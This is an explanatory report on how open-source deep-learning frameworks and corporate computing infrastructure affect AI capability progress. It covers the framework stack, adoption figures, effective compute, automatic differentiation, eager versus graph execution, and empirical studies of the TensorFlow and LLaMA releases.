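# How open-source deep-learning frameworks and corporate computing infrastructure affect the pace of AI progress

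## What are deep-learning frameworks and AI infrastructure, and what counts as capability progress?

A deep-learning framework is a software library for defining, training and running neural networks, the kind of program behind almost all modern AI. The best known are PyTorch, which began at Facebook (now Meta), and TensorFlow and JAX, which both began at Google. All three are open source, so anyone may read, copy and change the code for free. The hardware is harder to obtain. Training a leading model takes thousands of accelerators, chips specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. A few large companies own or rent most of the computing infrastructure on that scale, which consists of the accelerators and the networks and data centres needed to use them.

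The companies behind these tools often credit them with speeding up AI progress, as Meta does in the title of *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022). Whether this is true, and how large the effect is, depends on what the tools do and what counts as progress.

### How training works

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic containing adjustable numbers called parameters. The larger of the two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 116.8 billion of them. The parameters start out random, so the network's first outputs are noise. Training then repeats one cycle for each batch of examples, such as passages of text. The network predicts each next word, and a formula called the loss expresses the gap between the predictions and the real words as a single number. The program calculates how a small change in each parameter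 would affect the loss, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. For example, if a parameter is 2, the loss rises by 0.5 per unit increase in it, and the step size is 0.1, the new value is 2 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.95. OpenAI trained its models this way on trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words).

Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the total used to train a model is its training compute.

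### From model code to data centre

A researcher starts with model code, often a few hundred lines of Python that define the network's parts and how they connect. Much of this code already exists. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, maintains a library called Transformers with ready-made definitions of more than 400 designs, according to the company's *Transformers v5* (2025).

A deep-learning framework turns lines of code into operations on a chip. It also computes how each parameter affects the loss (automatic differentiation), which researchers once had to derive by hand. MLSysBook's *AI Frameworks*, a chapter of an online textbook, compares a framework to an operating system because both let people write programs without knowing the details of the hardware.

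A compiler sits below the framework and rewrites whole sequences of operations to run faster. The accelerator then runs kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation or several fused together. Fusing saves time because each separate kernel has to read its inputs from the chip's memory and write its results back, which can take longer than the arithmetic. Compilers can generate kernels automatically, but engineers write the most important ones by hand.

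The accelerator does the arithmetic, thousands of numbers at a time. GPUs were graphics chips until Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, a platform that let programmers use them for general computation. But one chip is far too slow to train a large model. OpenAI's larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100, or about 240 years on a single chip. Five thousand of them would finish in two and a half weeks if the network between them kept up, since the chips must constantly exchange results. To train Gemini, its main family of models, Google linked its TPUs in groups of 4,096 and joined the groups through its own networks, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. Google split the model across the chips within each group and gave different groups different portions of the data. It spread the training over several data centres, partly to guard against a power failure and partly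 because a single site has limited space and electricity. Power is now a serious constraint on the whole industry. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, about what New York state draws at its peak.

OpenAI's model card and Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* list some of the layers each company uses, and Google Cloud names the compiler and kernels Google uses to serve its models.

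| Layer | OpenAI's gpt-oss | Google's Gemini | Open or private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch | JAX | Open source |
| Compiler | Triton | XLA | Open source |
| Kernels | Triton kernels, FlashAttention | Pallas kernels | Tools open; some kernels private |
| Software that coordinates the fleet | Not disclosed | Pathways | Mostly private |
| Accelerator | Nvidia H100 | TPU | Private design, for sale or rent |
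| Network and data centre | Not disclosed | Google's own | Private |

So the stack is open mostly in its upper half, and even there some of the code is private. CUDA is free to download, but Nvidia keeps much of its code closed. OpenAI trained on the public PyTorch but also refers to its own "field-leading training stack." At the bottom of the stack, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. An outsider can therefore use the same framework as Google and still lack its large supply of chips and the private code that keeps them in full use.

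Some firms work on every layer at once. Gupta and Krishnan (2025), two engineers at Google Cloud, describe the company's newest TPU and its software as designed together. Joint design makes it hard to tell how much of a speed-up came from the chip and how much from the software.

### Who built the frameworks

Early deep-learning frameworks came from outside the large companies. Torch appeared in 2002 and ran each operation as soon as the program reached it, a style now called eager execution. Theano followed from the University of Montreal in 2007. Its users instead described the entire calculation as a graph first, which the software could then optimise, differentiate and send to a GPU. In 2013 the University of California, Berkeley released Caffe, with fast routines for image recognition.

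Companies began backing frameworks after AlexNet, a neural network, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. Google released TensorFlow in 2015, with a fixed graph that it could divide among many machines. In 2016, Microsoft released CNTK and Amazon adopted MXNet, which had started as a joint project of several universities. Facebook launched PyTorch the same year. It kept Torch's eager style but let people write in Python, so a researcher could stop a program halfway and inspect the numbers. Google released JAX in 2018. It treats a model as a plain mathematical function, which the software can differentiate, compile or spread over many chips.

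Synced (2020), a publication on AI research, traces the style of TensorFlow and CNTK to Theano and that of PyTorch to Torch. The basic designs were thus public before Google or Facebook released their frameworks. The companies added engineering on a scale that no university group could pay for, and any estimate of their contribution has to use a world that already had Theano and Torch as its baseline, rather than a world without frameworks.

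### How many people use each one

PyTorch leads on most current measures of use, but the published percentages measure different things, and one of them changed meaning when it was repeated. The PyTorch Foundation's *PyTorch Grows as the Dominant Open Source Framework for AI and ML* gives PyTorch a "63% adoption rate" in model training, which is a share of users. The figure comes from a report by the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that houses the PyTorch Foundation. Meta's *How PyTorch unlocks AI research and productization at scale* (2025) gives the same number as 63% of "training models", which is a share of models. The PyTorch Foundation also states that over 70% of AI research implementations use PyTorch, but it doesn't explain which implementations were counted.

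The figure was higher for research papers. *A Comparative Survey of PyTorch vs TensorFlow for Deep Learning* (2025) reports that PyTorch appeared in about 80% of the papers that named a framework at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. A general survey of software developers that year had TensorFlow slightly ahead. Both can be right, since researchers moved to PyTorch first and companies had older systems to maintain. InfoQ (2024) reported that more than 20,000 papers and 140,000 code repositories used PyTorch within a year, but these counts don't show its share of the total.

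People's code is better evidence of which frameworks they use than their opinions are. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) counted the libraries loaded in programs on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. PyTorch has been overtaking TensorFlow there since late 2023, although TensorFlow still leads when all years are added together. In December 2025 Hugging Face dropped TensorFlow from its Transformers library, leaving PyTorch as the only framework it runs on. People and automated systems install Transformers more than three million times a day.

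Surveys that ask other questions produce different rankings. Of 135 practitioners who answered the Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning's *The State of Production ML in 2025* (2025), 35% named PyTorch or a library built on it as their main tool. The question covered all of machine learning, not just deep learning, and the runner-up was scikit-learn, a library for older statistical methods. IT Brand Pulse's *Brand Leader Report AI Model Development Frameworks March 2026* (2026), a marketing survey of brand reputation, put TensorFlow about six points ahead of PyTorch in one vote, but PyTorch won the vote on innovation by 45.0% to 29.8%.

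None of these figures weights frameworks by the amount of computing done with them, which would be the most useful measure for progress at the frontier. Such a measure would probably raise JAX's standing considerably, because a few enormous training runs at one company barely register in a count of papers or repositories. Google trained Gemini 3 Pro with JAX, and Google DeepMind (2026) also lists JAX for a July 2026 robotics model.

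### What counts as capability progress

Capability progress is improvement in what the best available models can do. It differs from AI becoming cheaper or more widely used, although better tools can cause all three.

Researchers can measure capability progress by models' loss on text they have not seen, or by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. The loss is precise but is a poor guide to how useful a model is. Once the leading models answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, and scores on the harder benchmark that replaces it are not comparable with the old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) addresses this by placing many benchmarks and models on a single scale of capability.

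Such a scale makes it possible to estimate how much methods have improved, apart from the growth of computing. Researchers can measure how much less training compute later models need to reach the same capability, or how much capability rises with the same compute. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted lines through groups of such models and found that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median near 10. The paper calls this method "quite unreliable", because so few models qualify for each comparison.

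### Effective compute

A common way to put methods and computing into one quantity is effective compute:

C = A × T

Here T is training compute and A is the efficiency of the methods, relative to some starting year. Suppose that compute grows fourfold in a year and that methods become three times as efficient:

In year 1, A = 1 and T = 10²⁴ FLOP, so C = 10²⁴. In year 2, A = 3 and T = 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so C = 1.2 × 10²⁵.

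The second model performs as well as one trained with year-1 methods and twelve times the compute of the first. These growth rates are close to published estimates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also estimates that effective compute in pre-training, the long first phase of training, grows more than tenfold a year. It estimates that GPT-4 had 10⁵ to 10⁶ times the effective compute of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released about four years earlier, and that better methods contributed a factor of 5 to 50. Dividing the total increase by that factor gives a roughly 20,000-fold increase in raw compute.

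A is much less certain than the other factor. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that it grows by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. One reason is that A may not be a single number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some improvements yield more in larger training runs, in which case A depends on T and multiplying the two gives only an approximation.

The formula also hides where frameworks come in, because faster software often shows up in T. Training compute is itself a product:

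T = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, the 2.1 million chip-hours of OpenAI's model would come to about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Kernels that raised utilisation to 50% would give 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the same chips in the same time. An estimate of A that starts from FLOP counts does not include this gain. Treating "algorithmic progress" as everything that software contributed therefore gives the frameworks too little credit here, and perhaps too much elsewhere, since A also includes ideas that do not depend on them.

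### Three routes to faster progress

Tools and fleets could speed up capability progress by letting each researcher run more experiments. If a new idea takes an afternoon to try instead of a month, people try more ideas, find the good ones sooner, and A grows faster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a better training method can go straight into the next large run, without building a factory first. Shared code should help in the same way. A developer of SGLang, a program for running language models, credits Transformers with letting the team spend "less time on model reimplementation and more time on kernel optimization". This is a testimonial from a launch announcement, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect is.

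Better compilers and kernels get more useful work out of each chip, which raises utilisation and therefore T. This route is the easiest to measure, because anyone with the hardware can time the same model before and after a software change.

Finally, large fleets permit larger training runs by supplying more chips, and the framework has to make ten thousand of them work together as one machine. Poor software limits how much the extra chips help, because chips that wait for each other raise the electricity bill without adding to T.

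These gains multiply. If methods become 20% more efficient, utilisation rises from 40% to 50% and the number of chips doubles, effective compute triples (1.2 × 1.25 × 2 = 3). More chips can also help researchers find better methods, because they usually test a method in many small runs before using it in a large one, and the small runs need accelerators too. A company that buys accelerators to train bigger models can therefore also run more experiments.

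## How does a framework speed up research?

Frameworks speed up research by automatically computing derivatives, which measure how much the loss changes per unit of change in a parameter. Before frameworks did this, researchers worked out the derivatives of every new model on paper and then programmed them. Later frameworks also made models easier to write and debug.

### Automatic differentiation

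A very small model has a single parameter, w. It multiplies an input x by w, and the loss y is the squared gap between the result and the correct answer t:

y = (wx − t)²

If w = 2, x = 3 and t = 5, the model predicts 6, which is 1 too high. In the forward pass, a framework does the calculation in small steps and records each one. In the backward pass, it goes through the steps in reverse, multiplying the derivatives together.

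| Step | Forward pass | Derivative of the step | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply: a = wx | a = 2 × 3 = 6 | x = 3 | Effect of w on the loss: 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Subtract: b = a − t | b = 6 − 5 = 1 | 1 | Effect of a on the loss: 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Square: y = b² | y = 1² = 1 | 2b = 2 | Effect of b on the loss: 2 |

The last column runs from bottom to top and ends with 6, so a small increase in w raises the loss by about 6 times as much. Calculating the loss directly confirms this, since raising w from 2 to 2.01 raises the loss from 1 to 1.0609, an increase of about 6 × 0.01. A training step with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers w from 2 to 1.94 and the loss from 1 to 0.67.

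The framework only needs a derivative rule for each basic operation, such as multiplying or squaring. It can then differentiate any model that combines them, including one with loops and branches, because it follows the steps the program executed.

Without a framework, the researcher would derive the formula 2x(wx − t) by hand and write separate code for it. This is easy with one parameter, but if the researcher adds another, v, so that the loss becomes (vwx − t)², the formula for w changes to 2vx(vwx − t), and v needs its own, 2wx(vwx − t). In a network with dozens of layers, changing one layer can alter the formulas for many others. *DyNet* (Neubig, Dyer and colleagues, 2017), a paper on a framework built mainly by university researchers, points out that the model and its derivative code easily "get out of sync". A program with outdated derivatives still runs, so a researcher may see only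 that the model learns badly and give up on a good idea.

Another way to get the derivatives is to nudge each parameter in turn and see how the loss changes, as in the check above. This needs no formulas, but it takes at least one extra run of the model per parameter. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, timed both methods on a formula from physics with 50 variables. Nudging took 28.6 times as long as evaluating the formula once, while a forward and backward pass took about twice as long, a ratio that stayed close to two however many variables they used. For a model with billions of parameters, only the backward pass is practical. Its main drawback is memory use, since the framework has to keep the intermediate results until it needs them.

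Automatic differentiation is much older than the corporate frameworks. Baydin and colleagues trace the first fully automatic version to 1980 and a neural-network system that included it to 1988. Yet *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* (Baydin and Pearlmutter, 2014) still found that practitioners made "scant use" of such tools. Theano and Torch were already changing that before Google released TensorFlow. The frameworks contributed by putting automatic differentiation in the same library as fast GPU routines and ready-made layers, so researchers would use it without having to study it.

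### Graph execution and eager execution

Theano's graph style and Torch's eager style differ in when the framework does the arithmetic. In a graph program, the line a = wx creates a symbol for a multiplication that the framework will do later. In an eager program, the framework multiplies w by x as soon as it runs that line.

The difference matters most in debugging. In an eager program, the researcher can print `a`, see that it is 6 when it should be 5, and look for the cause on the lines just above. Neubig and colleagues explain that in a graph program, many mistakes appear only when the graph runs, far from the code that caused them. *PyTorch* (Paszke, Lerer and colleagues, 2019) presents it as an advantage that print statements and ordinary Python debuggers work in PyTorch as they do in other Python code.

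Eager execution also suits models whose structure changes with the input, such as a network that processes a sentence by following its grammar. For "old dogs sleep", it would combine "old" with "dogs", then the result with "sleep". The next sentence may have a different structure, so one fixed graph doesn't fit both. In an eager framework, the researcher writes an ordinary Python function to work through the sentence, and the framework records the function's steps. Theano and TensorFlow could handle some of these cases with special operations for loops and conditions, but those operations looked quite unlike normal code and were hard to use correctly.

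An eager framework loses some speed because it receives operations one at a time, so it can't fuse several into one kernel or rearrange them. Paszke and colleagues were willing to lose 10% of speed for a much simpler tool, but not 100%. In their tests of six models on a single GPU, PyTorch's speed was always within 17% of the fastest framework's. They say the gap was small because the frameworks all used the same Nvidia libraries for most of the arithmetic, and because Python could queue operations faster than the GPU could execute them. On one image-recognition model, executing the operations took about three times as long as queueing them.

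Google moved towards the eager style in stages. Shankar and Dobson (2017) announced it in *Eager Execution* as an experimental option for TensorFlow, listing faster debugging and support for models of varying structure among its benefits. In *TensorFlow Eager*, Google engineers Agrawal, Modi and colleagues (2019) acknowledged that graphs hinder "rapid prototyping". In their design, code ran eagerly unless the user marked a function for conversion into a graph. TensorFlow 2.0, released on 30 September 2019, made eager execution the default. In the release announcement, TensorFlow (2019) attributed the redesign to user demand for a platform that was both powerful and easy to use.

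In *PyTorch 2*, Ansel, Yang and colleagues (2024) say more bluntly that graph frameworks switched to eager execution because of researchers' "overwhelming preference" for it. Most of them work at Meta and have an interest in that explanation, but Google's engineers had already described the same drawbacks of graph execution. PyTorch has since moved toward graphs. Its compiler, released in 2023, picks out sequences of operations from a running Python program, turns them into graphs and leaves the rest to Python. Users of either framework can now write eagerly and compile the parts that need to be fast.

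PyTorch's eager style had other forerunners besides Torch. Paszke and colleagues credit Chainer and DyNet with pioneering it for building models in Python. In its developers' tests, DyNet ran about as fast as the graph frameworks, or faster. So researchers would probably have had a usable eager framework without PyTorch, though perhaps a less polished one with fewer maintainers.

### What practitioners report

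Researchers preferred eager execution, but that doesn't prove it made them faster. Paszke and colleagues concede that the effect of their design on ease of use "is hard to measure", so they counted mentions of PyTorch in papers instead.

Companies have reported larger speedups. Facebook (2021) reported that training and tuning one of Instagram's largest recommendation models could take months before PyTorch and took weeks or even days afterwards. But its engineers had also rebuilt the system that splits such models across machines, and the company did not separate the effects of the two changes. Facebook also gave more precise but smaller figures. After one team moved its video models to PyTorch, they ran 14% faster and loaded 24% faster. Both figures describe finished models, so they are weak evidence of how much time researchers saved.

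For *How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI*, Langenkamp and Yue (2022) interviewed 23 machine-learning practitioners. All 23 used PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX and described open-source tools as a crucial part of their work. A summary of the research by Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell describes three effects.

Deep-learning frameworks standardised the field. There were at least five in 2016, but practitioners in the West later settled on three, which came to feel alike. Models became standard too. By 2022, anyone with the right hardware could download a network with more than 170 billion parameters, whereas ten years earlier building one with a million had been a substantial engineering project.

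Frameworks made experiments quicker and new kinds of experiment possible. According to the summary, PyTorch Lightning, an add-on that summarises a model's parameters, saves hours of debugging. Eager execution also made it much less work to build models such as Tree-LSTMs, networks that follow the grammar of a sentence. The summary overstates this gain when it calls Tree-LSTMs "previously unimaginable" in graph frameworks. Agrawal and colleagues cite a network of the same general kind from 2011, and Neubig and colleagues accept that graph frameworks could handle varying structures in principle.

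Communities also formed around the tools. Users answered each other's questions, reported faults and contributed code, and some went on to work for the companies behind the projects. A PyTorch user with a technical problem could usually solve it with one web search.

Interviews are useful for learning how a tool helps, but measuring how much it helps takes controlled experiments. Everyone in the study used the frameworks, so there was no comparison group, and the participants could not know how they would have worked with improved versions of older tools.

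How much a framework speeds up research depends on both the coding hours it saves and how long the rest of the project takes. Suppose a project takes ten days, four for writing and debugging code and six for training runs. A framework that halves the coding time cuts the total to eight days, so the researcher finishes projects only 1.25 times as fast.

### How shared code spreads a method

A common framework helps most when one group wants to build on another's idea. Papers leave out many details, such as the exact starting values of the parameters. A group that works from the paper alone has to guess them, and if its results are poor, it can't tell whether the method or a wrong guess caused them. With the original code, the group can check that it gets the published result, then change one part and run the model again. Automatic differentiation makes that change easy, because the framework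 computes the new derivatives from the changed code. And since PyTorch users can replace any component, they can often move the new part into a different model.

Open-source code can help researchers reproduce a new result within days. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model trained to reason through problems. Its accompanying paper explained how rewarding a model for correct final answers could teach it to reason, but DeepSeek did not release its training code. Four days later, a group led by Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, released TinyZero, which reproduced the effect in a small model on a number puzzle for less than $30 of computing. The group had adapted veRL, an open-source training library from ByteDance, and anyone could then download and modify TinyZero.

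The replication was fast because it started from a working training library. But the task was a puzzle, which is much simpler than building a frontier model, and repeating a result is easier than discovering it. The case is good evidence that shared code spreads methods quickly, but weaker evidence that it leads to new discoveries sooner.

Shared code works the same way inside a company. According to Facebook, once someone implements a new training technique in PyTorch, hundreds of engineers on different teams can try it. A private framework could also give a firm this benefit, but an open-source one extends it to outsiders and lets the firm use their code in return.

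### Are frameworks still the bottleneck?

Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell judged that writing a model in a framework was "no longer a bottleneck" in 2022. They expected attention to shift to tools for managing data and large pre-trained models. They also quoted Soumith Chintala, one of PyTorch's creators, who thought the next contest would be over compilers.

Chintala was right about compilers, at least for PyTorch, which released its own the following year. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell's more specific forecast has done less well. They gave a 70% chance that ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, would become the dominant link between frameworks and the layers below them. PyTorch's compiler uses a different format, and Ansel and colleagues report that ONNX did not support all of PyTorch's operations.

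Coding agents provide a harder test of the main claim. In *VibeTensor*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write an entire PyTorch-style framework at Nvidia in about two months. The core has 63,543 lines of code, including its own automatic differentiation and memory management, and the agents also wrote almost 54,000 lines of tests. People set the goals and priorities but did not review individual changes. The agents kept a change if the program compiled, passed its tests and, for selected operations, gave the same answers as PyTorch.

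The result worked well enough to train three small models, but its speed was uneven. One kernel for attention, the operation that relates the words in a text to one another, ran 1.54 times as fast as PyTorch's version in the forward pass of one training set-up, but only 0.67 times as fast on another task. Parts that were correct on their own could also be slow together, which Xu and colleagues call a "Frankenstein" effect. One bug, caused by reusing memory that had not been cleared, appeared only after many training steps, so a single-step test would have missed it.

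The project supports the forecast in one respect, since building a framework no longer has to take a large team several years. But the agents had a mature framework, PyTorch, to copy and to check their answers against, which a team inventing the first framework would not have had. They also built on other public code, including Triton. They kept eager execution, which Xu and colleagues consider well suited to debugging and rapid iteration. Agents find mistakes by running code and reading the errors, so immediate results probably help them for the same reason they help people.

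Frameworks can thus remain essential even when better ones would save little time. In the ten-day project, the framework had already cut coding from four days to two. If an agent cuts coding to half a day, the project takes six and a half days, and even a perfect framework could save only that half-day. The other six days are spent on training runs, which faster kernels or more chips could shorten.

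## What have experiments found about the effect of open tools?

Langenkamp and Yue's interviews had no comparison group of people working without open frameworks. An experiment can create one by withholding tools from some people at random. Yue, Hamilton and Bojinov did this in a data-science contest, reported in *Nailing Prediction*, and the teams without modelling libraries built clearly worse models. When a company releases a tool to everyone at once, nobody is randomly left without it, so researchers have to look for a comparison elsewhere.

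### A contest without modelling libraries

According to their slides on the experiment, Bojinov, Yue and Hamilton recruited teams of one or two people from leading US universities for a 48-hour Kaggle contest with prizes for the best models. Each team received data on water pumps in Tanzania, such as their location, type and management, and had to predict which ones worked. Of the 122 teams that started, 61 could use any software. The other 61 could not use libraries for models more advanced than generalised linear models, which are essentially weighted sums of the inputs. That ruled out ready-made neural networks and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Restricted teams could still write such models themselves and use libraries to prepare the data. Automatic checks found no violations.

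The contest scored predictions by log loss, which is lower when a team gives a higher probability to the actual outcome. If a pump had failed, a team that had put the chance of failure at 80% received a loss of 0.22, and a team that had put it at 20% received 1.61.

The restriction cost teams almost 30% of the possible gain over a baseline. The paper's abstract instead states that unrestricted teams did "30% better in log-loss error", which sounds like a 30% lower loss. The slides show that the researchers had rescaled the losses so that the baseline scored 0 and the best entry scored 1:

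normalised score = (baseline loss − team's loss) / (baseline loss − best loss)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline loss was 0.70 and the best was 0.30. An unrestricted team with a loss of 0.38 would score 0.8, and a restricted team with a loss of 0.50 would score 0.5. The gap in scores is 0.3, or 30% of the possible gain, but the unrestricted team's loss is only 24% lower than the restricted team's.

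The researchers also retrained the winning models from both groups on smaller and smaller parts of the data. The restriction worsened predictions as much as cutting the training data to 10–15% of the original. That is a difference of about seven to ten times, and the researchers call it tenfold in the abstract. It is the same effect as the 30% figure, expressed as an amount of data. Extra data usually helps less and less, so a modest improvement in predictions can be worth a large multiple of the data. The multiple depends on the data set and the models, and it can't be applied to the training of a language model.

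Only 68 of the 122 teams submitted a score, 37 in one group and 31 in the other. If, for example, the weakest restricted teams gave up, the remaining ones would be unusually good, and the experiment would underestimate the restriction's effect. Bojinov and colleagues found no apparent imbalance from drop-out, and they report that differences in participation or effort did not drive the result. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly reliable, but its size is uncertain because there were so few teams. Participants had expected a larger effect.

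### Which skills the libraries replaced

A library could help beginners most, by doing what they can't do themselves, or experts most, because they know how to use it. Bojinov and colleagues' experiment found evidence of both. Teams with more general skill, such as experience working as a data scientist, lost less when they had no libraries, while teams with more specific skill, such as knowing scikit-learn, gained more from having them. When the researchers combined both kinds of skill into one measure, they found no relationship between this measure and the effect of the libraries.

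The best restricted team concentrated on feature engineering, turning the raw data into more informative inputs. For instance, a team might replace a pump's installation date with its age. Choosing such inputs takes judgement about the problem. The best unrestricted team tried several ready-made models, including random forests and three libraries for boosting, a method in which each new decision tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. It then submitted whichever model did best on data held back for testing. The ready-made models replaced some of this judgement, but the team still had to know which ones to try and how to run them.

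Yue and colleagues call this mechanism "Tools-as-Skill". It fits the history of automatic differentiation, which saved researchers from doing the calculus by hand but required them to learn a framework. The evidence for it is weaker than for the main result, because dividing the 68 teams by group and by high or low skill leaves an average of 17 teams in each subgroup.

### From water pumps to deep learning

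The contest could overstate the effect of open tools on deep-learning research in some ways and understate it in others. The short deadline made the lack of libraries a greater handicap, because a restricted team had little time to write its own random forest. A company could take a few weeks to write one and then share it with all its staff. Most participants were also students, who had less experience than a professional team. But a group training a large neural network without any framework would have far more to replace, because predicting pump failures from a table doesn't require a cluster of GPUs or derivatives for billions of parameters.

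The experiment also compared having modelling libraries with having none. Researchers rarely face that choice, since without PyTorch they would have used TensorFlow, Chainer or an improved Theano. Adding one more tool can help much less. *AutoKaggle* (2024) tested this by giving an additional library of machine-learning tools to a system of AI agents that enters data-science contests. The agents' task completion rate rose by 27.5% with all the tools and by 30% with only the data-cleaning tools, but their best solutions barely improved. The developers had expected this, because the library mostly repackaged functions from scikit-learn and pandas, a widely used library for tabular data. Later agents are much more capable, so the percentages are out of date, but the reason the best solutions barely improved still applies.

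The contest also did not test whether it matters that a library is open source. A paid library with the same functions would have helped the unrestricted teams just as much. Openness matters because it lets many more people get the tool and learn to use it, and that effect shows up across a whole labour market or research community.

### The release of TensorFlow

Google surprised most of the industry when it made TensorFlow open source in November 2015. Rock (2022), in *Engineering value*, treated the release as a natural experiment, an event that affects some firms more than others for reasons they did not choose. Rock measured each publicly traded company's AI skills by counting those its employees reported on LinkedIn, and followed the companies from 2014 to 2017. The data covered more than 180 million job records and 52 million skill records.

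Rock then used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much two groups changed. If firms with many AI skills gained an average of $5 billion in market value after the release and firms with few gained $3 billion, the estimated effect of the release would be the extra $2 billion, assuming both groups would otherwise have gained the same amount. Rock compared firms by their quantity of AI skills rather than dividing them into two groups, adjusted for each firm's assets and its employees' education, and excluded Google.

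After the release, each additional 1% of AI skills was associated with $7.2–11.2 million more market value, depending on what else Rock adjusted for (the abstract gives about $11 million). Most of this came from the firms with the most AI skills. When Rock removed the top fifth, the $11.2 million estimate fell to $3.1 million and was statistically significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard. Another analysis compared firms that already had deep-learning skills with a weighted mix of similar firms that did not. The estimated gain was $14.3 billion per firm, with a standard error of $4.9 billion, but only 60 firms had such skills.

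Rock's explanation is that TensorFlow made deep learning easier to learn. Rock described skilled people as a bottleneck that high wages alone could not remove in *Can Engineers Boost Corporate Value?* (2018), an MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy interview about an earlier version of the research. When a skill becomes easier to learn, more people learn it, and employers can expect to pay less for it. This makes a firm's earlier investments in data and AI systems more valuable.

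A hypothetical firm has a project that brings in $5 million a year and needs 20 engineers at $200,000 each. Their pay comes to $4 million, which leaves a profit of $1 million. If investors expect the pay for such engineers to fall to $150,000, the expected profit doubles to $2 million. The firm's market value rises at once, even though its models predict no better than before and it hasn't hired anyone.

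The rise in market value is evidence that investors expected more people to have AI skills, not that AI capabilities advanced faster. Rock also looked for higher productivity and found little sign of it. From 2014 to 2017, firms with more AI skills did not have measurably higher revenue, or value added, for a given amount of assets and educated staff. Firms can take years to reorganise around a new technology, so benefits may have come later. But if productivity had risen, it would have shown only that companies were using AI better, which they can do without any advance in the best models.

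It is also uncertain how much of the change TensorFlow caused. Rock's data are quarterly, so anything else that made AI skills more plentiful in late 2015 could have produced the same pattern, and Rock allows for "a concurrent shock". Two findings support TensorFlow as the cause. Employees began adding deep-learning skills to their LinkedIn profiles much faster around the release, and the value attached to management or advertising skills did not jump in the same way. However, Rock acknowledges that firms with AI assets had tended to do better than others even before the release.

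### An open model and research activity

A larger supply of skilled people could still speed up capability progress if some of them did research, but Rock did not study whether they did. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, measured researchers' activity directly, though after the release of a model rather than a framework. On 24 February 2023, Meta made its language model LLaMA, including its trained parameters, available to researchers. Habibi counted weekly GitHub contributions, mostly code changes, by about 6,400 people who had worked on the code for papers about language models, and compared them with contributions by about 4,800 people who worked on popular projects unrelated to AI. Habibi excluded Meta's employees.

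The language-model researchers contributed less in the week of the release, perhaps because they were trying out LLaMA. Their activity then climbed for several weeks and levelled off. Habibi's estimates of the overall increase range from 40% to 140%, depending on the method and the period.

These figures average each person's percentage change, so they can be much larger than the change in total activity. If one researcher goes from 1 contribution a week to 4 and another from 100 to 110, their average increase is 155%, but together they contribute only 13% more. Habibi chose this measure to keep the most active people from dominating the result, and reports that the finding also holds for raw counts.

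A bigger problem is the timing, because interest in language models had been surging since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The comparison group worked outside AI and would not have shared much of that surge. The language-model researchers' activity was already rising moderately relative to the comparison group before LLaMA came out, and OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three weeks after LLaMA. Habibi found a smaller but still significant increase in a period that ended before GPT-4, and adjusting for earlier trends made little difference. Even so, Habibi advises against strong causal claims, and the surge in interest could account for a good part of the increase.

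Habibi distinguishes raising the level of a technology from raising its rate of growth. If researchers replace an older open model with LLaMA, they gain once. If LLaMA also leads them to do more research, further improvements may come faster. More activity on GitHub is consistent with faster growth, but contributions include minor fixes as well as new methods. Habibi also cites MathCoder and WizardCoder, which others built on LLaMA. According to their developers, these models came close to GPT-4 or slightly beat it, MathCoder on a mathematics benchmark and WizardCoder on a coding benchmark. Outsiders had thus caught up with a leading model on narrow tasks, which is different from extending what the best models could do.

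LLaMA also gave researchers parameters from a training run that most of them could not have paid for, whereas a group that downloads PyTorch still needs chips to train a model. Results for open models therefore don't measure the effect of open frameworks.

### Start-ups

Research on start-ups covers a longer period but is less directly related to AI capabilities. *Open Source Software and Global Entrepreneurship* finds that when people in a country participate more in open-source projects on GitHub, more technology companies start there the following year. Prosperous countries might have more of both, so the study separates the effect of participation from that of prosperity by using instrumental variables, which are factors that should affect the number of new companies only through participation in open source. The result covers all open-source software, of which machine learning is a small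 part. *Open Source Innovation by Software Startup Firms* (2025) finds that US software start-ups active on GitHub are more likely to be bought or to go public, especially if they also hold patents.

The results for AI are more mixed. Impink and Wright's *Can startups generate a competitive advantage with open AI tools?* compared software start-ups that used open-source generative AI in developing open products with similar start-ups that did not. The start-ups that used it raised about 15% less funding, but those that aimed at broad markets and adopted a tool within six months of its release raised roughly 30% more.

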